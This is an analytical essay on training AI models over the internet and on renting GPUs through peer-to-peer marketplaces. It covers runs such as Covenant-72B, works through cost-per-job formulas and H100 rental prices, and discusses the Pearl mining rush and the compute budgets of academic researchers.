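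Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Distant machines can generate the attempts and send back only text, while a central group of GPUs updates the model. The distant machines need to download new versions of the model, but they can keep working with one that is a few steps out of date. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

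Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to make INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning can therefore go to scattered GPUs, although somebody first has to train the starting model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, in a centralised setting.

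### Covenant-72B

The most impressive result so far is a language model that strangers trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI trained the 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant AI later broke with. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and the project paid participants for useful contributions.

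Each participant, or peer, trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared its changes. The compression method, SparseLoCo, divides most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less data. Since the peers also communicated only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have in ordinary data-parallel training.

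The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was 82%.

Covenant AI also had to guard against peers that cheated. A program called a validator scored each peer's changes by applying them to the model and checking whether the model's errors fell on a small sample of text. Each peer had its own assigned data. If a peer's changes helped more on random text than on that data, the validator gave it a negative score, because it had probably copied another peer's work. The system also scaled each peer's changes so that no single peer could dominate the average.

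At most 20 peers contributed to a round, and the average was 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Peers uploaded their changes to storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company, so even this network relied partly on centralised infrastructure.

Each peer needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs a generation newer than the H100. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, so these peers were very different from home users. They probably had fast connections, too. Lidin and colleagues give the limits as 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, but these don't fit the 70-second exchange. With the compression they describe, one peer's changes come to about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload, and downloading the changes of 19 others would take about ten minutes. The figures roughly fit if the limits applied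 to each GPU, which would give a peer with eight GPUs about 4 Gbps for downloads.

The size of the run follows from a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to run the text through the model and 4 to calculate the gradient. So Covenant-72B took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind up to March 2026. Epoch's range for earlier runs goes up to 6 × 10²³, which would be larger. But the largest earlier run named in both sources, Nous Research's Consilience, comes to 2.9 × 10²³ by the same rule when Lidin and colleagues tested it.

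The model was compared with earlier models trained over the internet and with two trained on ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Model | Where its developer trained it | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
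|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

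This is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs, one of which scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B also roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. But LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, and developers have learned a lot about choosing training text since then. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained on public datasets from different years, and found that 2025 data was worth 12 times as much compute as 2019 data. Better text could easily have hidden a loss from training over the internet. To measure that loss, Covenant AI would have had to train the same model on the same data in a cluster. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B had mixed results against K2. It scored 26.3% to K2's 19.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 63.9% to K2's 79.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

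Marin, a larger open project that began at Stanford, is using a cluster in 2026 to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for any one token. The computing comes from a donation by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the plan at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, on 11 racks of 72 GPUs each. The planned compute is nearly six times what Covenant-72B used.

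Marin's 792 GPUs are also nearly six times as many as the 135 that contributed to Covenant-72B on average, if each peer had eight. Judging by the number of tokens in each round, the Covenant run must have taken about 80 days. So the two projects get a similar amount of arithmetic from each GPU per day, even though Covenant's GPUs communicate over the internet. The comparison is rough, because Marin's type of model is harder to run efficiently, but it suggests that Covenant-72B was small mainly because it had too few GPUs, rather than because its connections were slow.

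### How far internet training could grow

Epoch reached much the same conclusion in December 2025. It expected the bandwidth problem to be solvable but doubted that these networks could gather enough compute. The largest training runs over the internet had by then used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

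More recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later. That is roughly 5-fold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but fast growth was much easier in 2020, when the base was tiny.

To judge how large such networks could become, Epoch looked at two earlier ones. Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network that sustained that speed for 100 days could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to those of GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. This estimate is generous, because Folding@home gave its volunteers separate pieces of work that didn't require their computers to synchronise.

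The higher estimate is based on Bitcoin. Epoch values the network's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can't train AI models, so the comparison is about how much money a cryptocurrency can attract. It also weakens David Liberman's argument from Bitcoin's 26 gigawatts, because AI hardware costs so much more per watt that the same investment would buy only a small fraction of that capacity.

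Epoch concludes that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times as large, and that they could keep growing at the current rate for three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Even a network as well funded as Bitcoin would therefore hit the limit long before 2031. Epoch doesn't expect internet training to catch up this decade.

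Epoch may also have overestimated the starting point. It put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 that of a leading data centre. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days. Training took closer to 80 days, so the network's average speed must have been about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or less than 1/4,000 that of the data centre.

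### What a frontier model takes

The frontier may be closer than these comparisons imply. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, not 1/1,000. But Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the largest ones used more.

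The peer-to-peer marketplaces would struggle to reach even 10²⁶ FLOP. Vast.ai, io.net and Akash have about 32,000 GPUs between them, using the better-supported counts. If every one were an H100, all other customers left for 100 days, and the GPUs ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they worked as 4,000 nodes of eight GPUs, and the quality penalty continued to grow by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in the number of nodes, the result would be no better than a single cluster could achieve with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is much lower, because many of the GPUs are gaming cards and most of the rest already have customers or belong to hosts who want steady income.

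Having 10²⁶ FLOP also wouldn't be enough to make a Claude model. Anthropic gets so much out of that compute because of methods and data that it mostly keeps private, and finding those methods takes a lot of compute too. Researchers have to test many ideas to discover the few that work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

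labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a group that matched Anthropic in the number and quality of its researchers but had a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed. The exponents are rough, but they show why a cheap final training run doesn't let a small developer keep up with a large one.

The cost of the final run is also small compared with what Anthropic spends. H100s running at 30% of peak speed would take about 93 million GPU-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. At Akash's listed price of $2.73 an hour, that would cost around $250 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Besides final runs, developers use compute for experiments, failed runs, and answering customers' requests.

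### The same methods inside large companies

Companies with several data centres can also use low-communication training, and Google has done much of the research. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from April 2026, describes a version designed to keep a huge run going when hardware fails. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program collects changes from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for a few more, and leaves out any that have stopped. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. When a failed learner returns, it loads the latest parameters and continues.

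The Google team simulated how much this would help. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Ordinary training can drop the broken chips and continue with the rest, but in the simulation it got only 40% of the useful work the hardware could do. With 16 separate learners, the figure rose to 86%. At 150,000 chips, it rose from 88% to 99%. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the results for millions come from the simulation.

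The method also works over long distances. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. The connections between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, which is slow for a data centre but at least 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

Large companies have a good reason to want to spread training across sites, because they have trouble getting enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that they could build smaller data centres in different parts of the grid and train one model across them. According to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google has already trained Gemini across multiple sites, and Nvidia is building support for this into its networking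 software.

A hyperscaler using low-communication training has big advantages over a peer-to-peer network because it owns every site. It doesn't need to check for cheating, and it can install matching hardware and its own fibre. Better methods will make scattered GPUs more useful but may not narrow the gap with hyperscalers, which can adopt each improvement too. Epoch doesn't expect frontier developers to train over the public internet, since they can afford something more efficient.

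### Jobs that need no cluster

Much GPU work doesn't require distant machines to work together. The most common kind of training outside the large labs is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing open-weight model further, for example on a few thousand legal questions and answers. Adjusting all the parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 gigabytes, which two 80-gigabyte H100s in one machine can provide. A method called LoRA uses less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the developer also compresses the original model to 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 4 gigabytes and the whole job fits on a good gaming card.

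Batch inference means running a model on many inputs when nobody needs an immediate answer. Somebody with a million articles to summarise can give 1,000 to each of 1,000 hosts. An article of 2,000 words is about 12 kilobytes of text, so a 60 Mbps connection could carry around 600 of them a second, far more than one GPU can summarise. If a host disappears, the customer only has to send its unfinished articles to another. The model must fit on a single host's machine, which rules out the largest open-weight models for most hobbyists.

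In a parameter sweep, a researcher trains the same kind of model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), and compares the results. The runs are independent of each other. Patel and Han similarly paired training recipes and datasets from different years and trained a model on each pair. Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about nine hours at 30% of its peak speed. A researcher could rent a separate GPU for each pair and have all the results the next day.

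Developers also rely heavily on sweeps to find better methods, so scattered GPUs can do some frontier-style research even though they can't do the final run. But an idea that works at 10¹⁹ FLOP may fail in a run a million times as large. Before starting its big run, the Marin team trained four smaller models, with between 1.6 and 27.7 billion parameters, to check that the method would still work at larger scales. Huxiu reports that these tests took only about 1% of the final run's compute and revealed an instability that the team then fixed. Even 1% of that run is 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a single H100 nearly three years.

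## Whether the lower hourly price means cheaper work

Batch inference, fine-tuning and parameter sweeps don't need a cluster, so peer-to-peer markets can compete for them on price. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* puts AkashML's advertised savings at 70–85% "compared to traditional hyperscalers", but doesn't name a hyperscaler, a model or a price.

This is different from the discount on a GPU. AkashML is a managed service whose customers send requests to open-weight models and pay by the token. Someone who rents a GPU to run the same model pays for every hour, including the hours when no requests arrive. AkashML can save customers money by sharing one GPU among many of them and keeping it busy, but any company could do the same with GPUs in its own data centre. Comparing prices for the same chip is a better way to measure what the marketplace itself saves.

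### What an H100 costs to rent

"H100" can refer to the PCIe version, an ordinary plug-in card, or the SXM version, which has faster memory and faster links to the other GPUs in its server and usually costs more. The table covers only the SXM version. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) lists prices for both. Narahari writes for Akash, but Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) gives the same SXM prices for Lambda and CoreWeave, two neoclouds. The Vast.ai price comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, a daily tracker, and the price that neocloud customers actually paid comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

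| Seller | Price per GPU-hour | Date (2026) | Saving at Akash's average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $2.73 on average ($2.04 to $3.16) | 3 November | – |
| Vast.ai | $2.84 typical, from $2.14 | 14 November | 4% |
| Neoclouds, price paid | $2.74 | 16 October | 0% |
| Lambda, list price | $3.99 | 12 September | 32% |
| CoreWeave, list price | $6.16 | 12 September | 56% |
| Amazon, list price | $6.88 | 12 September | 60% |
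| Google, list price | $11.06 | 12 September | 75% |
| Microsoft, list price for eight GPUs | $12.29 | 12 September | 78% |

At $2.73, a saving of 70% requires a competitor that charges at least $9.10. Only Google and Microsoft's eight-GPU machine are that expensive.

Many customers of the large clouds pay less than the list price. Narahari reports that committing to several years cuts it by a third to a half, and that interruptible "spot" rentals on Amazon and Microsoft often cost 60–80% less. A 60% discount would bring Amazon's price down to $2.75, almost the same as Akash's. (Marketplaces have their own interruptible rentals, which started at about $1.73 on Vast.ai in September.)

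The $2.74 an hour that neocloud customers were paying in October most weakens the marketplaces' case, because it leaves them no discount. EconoTimes warns against comparing this figure directly with advertised prices. The figure also gives more weight to large rentals, and SemiAnalysis reports that most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year. Someone who wants one GPU for an afternoon can't get those terms, so for that customer the relevant comparison is Lambda's $3.99 or Amazon's $6.88.

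### From an hourly price to the cost of a job

A cheap machine can still be an expensive way to get work done. Take one unit of work to be what an H100 in a well-run data centre completes in an hour. The effective cost of a unit is then

P ÷ (s × u × k) + F ÷ N

where

- P is the hourly price
- s is the machine's speed relative to that H100
- u is the share of paid time in which the machine is working, rather than starting up or waiting for data
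- k is the share of its work that interruptions don't destroy
- F is the extra one-off cost of setup, staff time and data transfer
- N is the number of units in the job.

A GPU with a lower hourly price can cost more per job just because it is slower. An A100, the generation before the H100, averages $1.49 an hour on Akash. The H100 costs 83% more, so it is cheaper only for jobs it finishes more than 1.83 times as fast.

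The same calculation shows that gaming cards can be cheaper for some work. On 14 November, the typical price of an RTX 5090 on Vast.ai was $0.67 an hour, 76% less than an H100 there. When a model answers only a few requests at once, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. The RTX 5090 reads 1.79 terabytes a second and the H100 reads 3.35, so s is about 0.53 and a unit of work costs $1.25, still 56% less than on the H100. But the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so the model has to be fairly small. The H100's speed advantage also grows when many requests are processed together.

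### A batch job and a training job

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of document summarising to do, and compares Akash's $2.73 with Amazon's $6.88. Amazon's machine is the standard, so its s, u and k are all 1. The marketplace machines are slightly slower (s = 0.97), spend 5% of their paid time downloading the model and starting up (u = 0.95), and lose 2% of their work when hosts disappear (k = 0.98). These are assumptions, but plausible ones for a job made of thousands of separate tasks, because a lost host costs only the documents it was working on. The hourly price then becomes

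$2.73 ÷ (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ $3.02

If an engineer spends four extra hours on setup, at $75 an hour, that adds $300, or 30 cents per unit. The total is then $3.32 per unit, so a 60% discount yields a 52% saving. Data transfer barely matters, since a million articles of 12 kilobytes come to only 12 gigabytes. It would matter for video. Paying 9 cents a gigabyte to move 10 terabytes out of the company's existing cloud would shrink the saving to 39%.

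Amazon is cheaper for jobs smaller than about 78 units, because the company would save less on GPUs than the $300 it would pay for the engineer's extra time. This doesn't apply if the engineer already knows the marketplace and needs no extra time.

For a training job, suppose that the company instead wants to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 H100s, rented as eight machines from eight hosts. With 4 million tokens per step, the GPUs need about 10 seconds to do the arithmetic. Then the machines have to exchange gradients. At 16 bits per number, over connections of 1 gigabit per second, that takes

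2 × 8 billion × 16 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 256 seconds

The GPUs therefore work less than 4% of the time, and a unit of work costs about $73, more than ten times Amazon's price.

Low-communication training does much better. If it kept the GPUs busy 94.5% of the time, as in the Covenant-72B run, u would hardly be a problem. However, the loss of quality from using eight nodes is like a 1.5-fold cut in compute, so s falls to 0.67. Even with no interruptions and no extra staff time, a unit costs $4.33. That is below the list prices of Amazon and CoreWeave, but above Lambda's and 58% more than the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying. (Not every neocloud rental includes fast links between machines, so the company would have to check that it was getting a real cluster.)

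Interruptions also do more damage to a training job. In ordinary training, if each of n machines fails once every T hours on average, and each failure costs the whole group t hours, the share of work lost is roughly

n × t ÷ T

If each machine fails every 200 hours and each failure loses an hour of work, a machine working alone loses 0.5% of its work. Eight machines training together lose 4%, and 64 lose 32%. Low-communication methods can limit this loss by letting the remaining machines continue when one fails.

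Professional clusters have the same problem. In an example from SemiAnalysis's cost calculator, a cluster with 149 interruptions a month loses 13.5% of its potential work, and one with 249 loses 28.4%. The second loses more than twice as much because it has more interruptions and takes longer to recover from each, about 48 minutes instead of 37.

### The discount a job needs

Setting the two effective costs equal gives the discount at which the marketplace breaks even. If the competitor charges P₀ per unit of work, and f is the extra setup cost per unit (F ÷ N), the discount has to be more than

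1 − s × u × k × (1 − f ÷ P₀)

The summarising job costs the same on a marketplace as at a cloud provider when the marketplace's hourly price is 14% lower. The discount needed is 37% for low-communication training and 96% for ordinary training over the internet. Akash's average price is 60% below Amazon's and 32% below Lambda's, so the summarising job is cheaper on Akash than at either one. Someone who can get the $2.74 hourly price at a neocloud would still pay 21% more for the job on Akash.

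The formula also applies to two professional clusters. In SemiAnalysis's example, the less reliable cluster would have to be 17% cheaper per hour to match the other. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* describes a similar comparison, in which Amazon cost 9% more overall than Nebius at the same hourly price. Nebius paid SemiAnalysis for that study and came out cheapest in all three of the study's scenarios. Even if the 9% figure is right, it is small compared with the differences in list price. Hidden costs could cancel out a 10% discount, but they wouldn't cancel out a 60% discount unless the machines were very unreliable or the job needed fast links.

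### What happened when SemiAnalysis tried to rent

My assumed values for s, u and k would be better if someone had measured them across hundreds of rentals.

The closest thing to a test is a much smaller study, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, November 2025), which rated 84 GPU providers for SemiAnalysis, partly by renting machines and trying to use them.

SemiAnalysis gave Vast.ai a Bronze rating, the lowest it recommends. The first machine that Nanos and colleagues tried was in Czechia and worked, but they called reliability and performance "unpredictable" because a customer can't know how good the next host will be. They had to configure some things manually to get ordinary command-line access, and they didn't manage to try a multi-machine cluster.

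Three other platforms were rated one level lower, "Underperforming". After failing to get an H100 or H200 on Akash, Nanos and colleagues waited a few hours for a bid on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". Akash doesn't charge when it provides no machine, but an engineer's waiting time still costs money. Three hours at $75 an hour comes to $225, which would pay for 82 hours of an H100 at Akash's average price.

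Hyperbolic's H100 was ready in under 25 seconds, the fastest start in SemiAnalysis's testing. But the machine had outdated AI software, connections kept dropping, and eventually Nanos and colleagues couldn't create or reach any machines.

GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, with H100s at $2.15 an hour. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that they got booking errors for every SXM H100 and H200. They did get a PCIe H100 machine and one with two L40S cards, a cheaper data-centre model, in about two minutes each, but one of the two machines had no GPU drivers. Both were in cloud companies' data centres, so they were really testing a reseller, as with Hyperbolic.

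These are anecdotes about one or two machines per platform. One working machine in Czechia is little evidence about the roughly 5,000 others on Vast.ai, and one bad afternoon on Akash isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. The ratings also reflect the needs of customers who want clusters, security certificates and support. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts the conventional hosting companies OVHcloud and Hetzner in the same "Underperforming" group, and IBM Cloud in Bronze with Vast.ai. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in this market because it helps AI labs find GPUs at neoclouds. None of the four reviews includes a reply from the platform.

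Some of the findings are probably out of date. Akash had bids for H100s in November 2026, and Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs* advertises clusters with InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. A customer who rents one of these clusters avoids the slow exchanges in the training example, but only because its machines are all in one place. SemiAnalysis has also begun retesting every provider for the next edition, according to its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*.

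### Renting during a shortage

A marketplace could also be valuable if it has GPUs when the large clouds have none. During the shortage of early 2026, short-term rentals sold out. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, the number of GPUs in the training example, half the providers it asked had nothing left.

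Advertised prices gave little warning of this. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the monthly H100 index stays between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March, even though the same page marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Neoclouds usually keep their on-demand price fixed for long periods, so in a shortage customers find GPUs sold out before they see a higher price.

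On a marketplace, each host can raise its price as soon as demand grows. This makes it more likely that a GPU will be available, but not that it will be cheap. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports that the median offer for an H100 SXM on Vast.ai was $4.18 an hour on 31 May, more than Lambda's list price of $3.99 in July. The median may overstate what customers paid, since they take the cheapest offers first and leave the expensive ones listed. There were also only ten offers, and by mid-November only four. A customer who needed 64 GPUs would have had trouble on Vast.ai as well.

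For a while, anyone whose job fitted on a gaming card could have avoided most of the rise in H100 prices. Basu found that the RTX 3090, an older gaming card, had stayed at about 15 cents an hour on Vast.ai for six months before mid-May. H100 contracts went up by almost 40% while the 3090's price held steady.

### The Pearl mining rush

That protection ended when cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards. Pearl is a cryptocurrency that pays people to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Its promoters said miners would be doing useful AI work. Basu searched the most popular mining program for signs of AI software and found none. Pearl's network also accepted results from Basu's own program, which multiplied random numbers.

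The mining program came out on 15 May 2026. Within two weeks, the median hourly price of an RTX 3090 on Vast.ai rose 90%, from 14.5 to 27.6 cents. The price of an RTX 4090 rose 48%. Across budget cards, Basu puts the average increase since Pearl's launch at 38%, and the share of cards in use rose from 57% to 94%.

To separate Pearl's effect from the general demand for AI, Basu compared budget cards with data-centre GPUs, which miners used much less. Data-centre GPU prices rose by 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points of the budget cards' increase to Pearl. This assumes that both prices would have risen equally without Pearl. That is doubtful, because they had been moving differently all winter.

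Sources also disagree about when Pearl launched. Basu puts the launch around March and credits Pearl with raising the RTX 3090's utilisation from 57% to 77% that spring. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* puts it in late April. If the later date is right, something else must have caused part of that increase. The price jump after 15 May is much harder to explain without Pearl, since it followed six months of flat prices and affected many kinds of gaming card at once.

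Hosts had a financial reason to switch from AI rentals to mining. Tom's Hardware reports that an RTX 5090 could earn about $33.80 a day from mining, or $1.41 an hour. Since Vast.ai keeps a quarter of the rent, a host would have had to charge $1.88 an hour to earn as much from AI customers. Basu describes one miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl. The rush faded as mining income fell. By mid-November, the typical price of an RTX 3090 was down to 19.6 cents an hour, still about a third higher than before Pearl.

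Basu estimates that Pearl's network has the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, 16 times the number of GPUs on Vast.ai. So a lot of suitable hardware exists, and owners will put it to work quickly if the pay is good enough. But they can leave just as quickly for a better offer, and nothing in a peer-to-peer market reserves their cards for AI.

### What a host has to charge

Even without miners, there is a limit to how cheap these rentals can get. An owner who already has a gaming PC can ignore what it cost to buy, but running it uses electricity and wears it out. The lowest price that covers this is

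(electricity per hour + wear per hour) ÷ the host's share of the rent

Basu's estimates for the Pearl network work out to 350 watts per card. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a card uses 7 cents of electricity an hour. Hosts on Vast.ai keep 75% of the rental price, so they have to charge 9.3 cents an hour to cover the electricity. The cheapest RTX 3090 on Vast.ai in mid-November rented for 9.6 cents an hour, so its owner was either making almost nothing or had cheaper power.

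If wear adds another 3.5 cents (a $700 card that lasts for 20,000 hours of rental), the minimum rises to 14 cents. Where electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the minimum is 18.7 cents, close to the typical price of 19.6 cents. The rest of the computer also uses power, even when no one is renting it.

At the typical price, a host paying 20 cents for electricity keeps 7.7 cents an hour after the power bill, or $1.85 a day if the card is rented the whole time. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from September 2026, calls the profitability of such schemes "unproven". Some people take part anyway, and Salad, a platform for home computers mentioned in the article, lists more than 60,000 gaming GPUs active each day.

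Firms that buy H100s to rent them out have to recover the purchase price too. An older estimate by SemiAnalysis put the full cost at about $1.53 an hour for a fairly inefficient data-centre operator borrowing at 13% interest. To cover that cost after Vast.ai's commission, such a firm would need to charge $2.03 an hour and keep its GPUs rented all the time. The cheapest H100 SXM on Vast.ai in mid-November was $2.14 an hour. Hosts who have already bought their machines can charge less for a while, but they would have little reason to buy more.

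## What the marketplaces offer academics and startups

To rent a GPU through a marketplace, a researcher needs money, permission to spend it on rented machines, the skill to set one up, data that the rules allow on a stranger's computer, and a GPU that is available before the deadline. Marketplaces can lower the price and sometimes shorten the wait, but most of the other requirements depend on universities, funders and privacy law.

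### Researchers with no budget for GPU hours

In April 2024, a team at Brown University surveyed 50 AI researchers, most of them PhD students, from 35 institutions about the hardware they could use. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A 60% discount on hourly GPU prices does not help researchers who have no money to rent GPUs.

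Khandelwal and colleagues say the budgets are missing because owning hardware is cheaper than renting it. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon for five years. At Akash's average of $1.49 per GPU per hour, the same five years would cost about $522,000, so buying is still cheaper if the university keeps the machine busy more than 38% of the time (ignoring electricity and staff). Many campus machines are probably that busy, since respondents complained of queues of two to three days.

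Renting makes more sense at institutions that don't have a $200,000 machine for researchers to share. One professor at an American liberal arts college said the college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

The team recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the 85% is a rough figure, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on it. Two studies have newer data on researchers' GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) puts the median setup in 2025 language-processing papers at 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, the peak speed of four A100s.

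Waiting for compute matters more in AI than in most sciences because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe groups that prefer their own hardware because they know it will be available, although graduate students end up repairing machines and updating software. A student who rents avoids the repairs and the campus queue, but still has to set up the software and must also pick a reliable host.

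### Grant rules, purchasing and private data

Even researchers with grants may find it hard to spend the money on GPU rentals. Under US federal rules, universities generally charge overhead on services but not on large equipment. At a 50% rate, $5,000 of grant money buys $3,333 of GPU time, although some universities exempt cloud computing. A workshop report, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), calls public clouds "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research but attractive for short bursts of heavy use. It recommends including compute in grants.

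Purchasing offices may also want to check the supplier, but on Vast.ai the renter contracts with a host whose name the platform doesn't show. Choosing a certified data centre makes the purchase easier to justify, though it excludes the hobbyists who are supposed to make these markets different.

Some data can't go to an unknown host at any price. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a Dutch competition to predict who would have children. Teams could use any computer for the part based on survey data, but for the part based on population registers they had to work inside approved secure environments, which they could reach only from the European Economic Area and a few other countries.

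The secure environment with GPUs offered about 1,200 hours on machines with four A100s each. That much time would cost about $7,000 on Akash, but the teams couldn't have used Akash for this work. Three teams used the secure GPUs, and one failed to produce a valid entry, mainly because of difficulties with the environment. So these researchers lacked usable compute for reasons that a cheaper marketplace wouldn't fix. Researchers who work with public datasets and open-weight models don't have this problem.

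### What $5,000 buys

A researcher with $5,000 for GPU time and no overhead to pay could buy about 3,000 hours of useful work on an A100 through Akash, or 1,650 on an H100. Each useful hour costs about $1.65 on an A100 and $3.02 on an H100, with the same allowance for slow machines, start-up and interruptions as in the document-summarising job.

Fine-tuning is so cheap that the grant hardly limits it. Taking a model with 8 billion parameters through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, requires

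6 × 8 billion × 15 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Two H100s can do this in about 20 minutes for $2. A hundred attempts with different settings would cost $200, less than three hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour.

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, often fits too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports taking about six hours on one A100 to train a crosscoder, a tool for comparing a model's internal features at different stages of its training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) needed about 600 A100-hours in total, including preliminary experiments.

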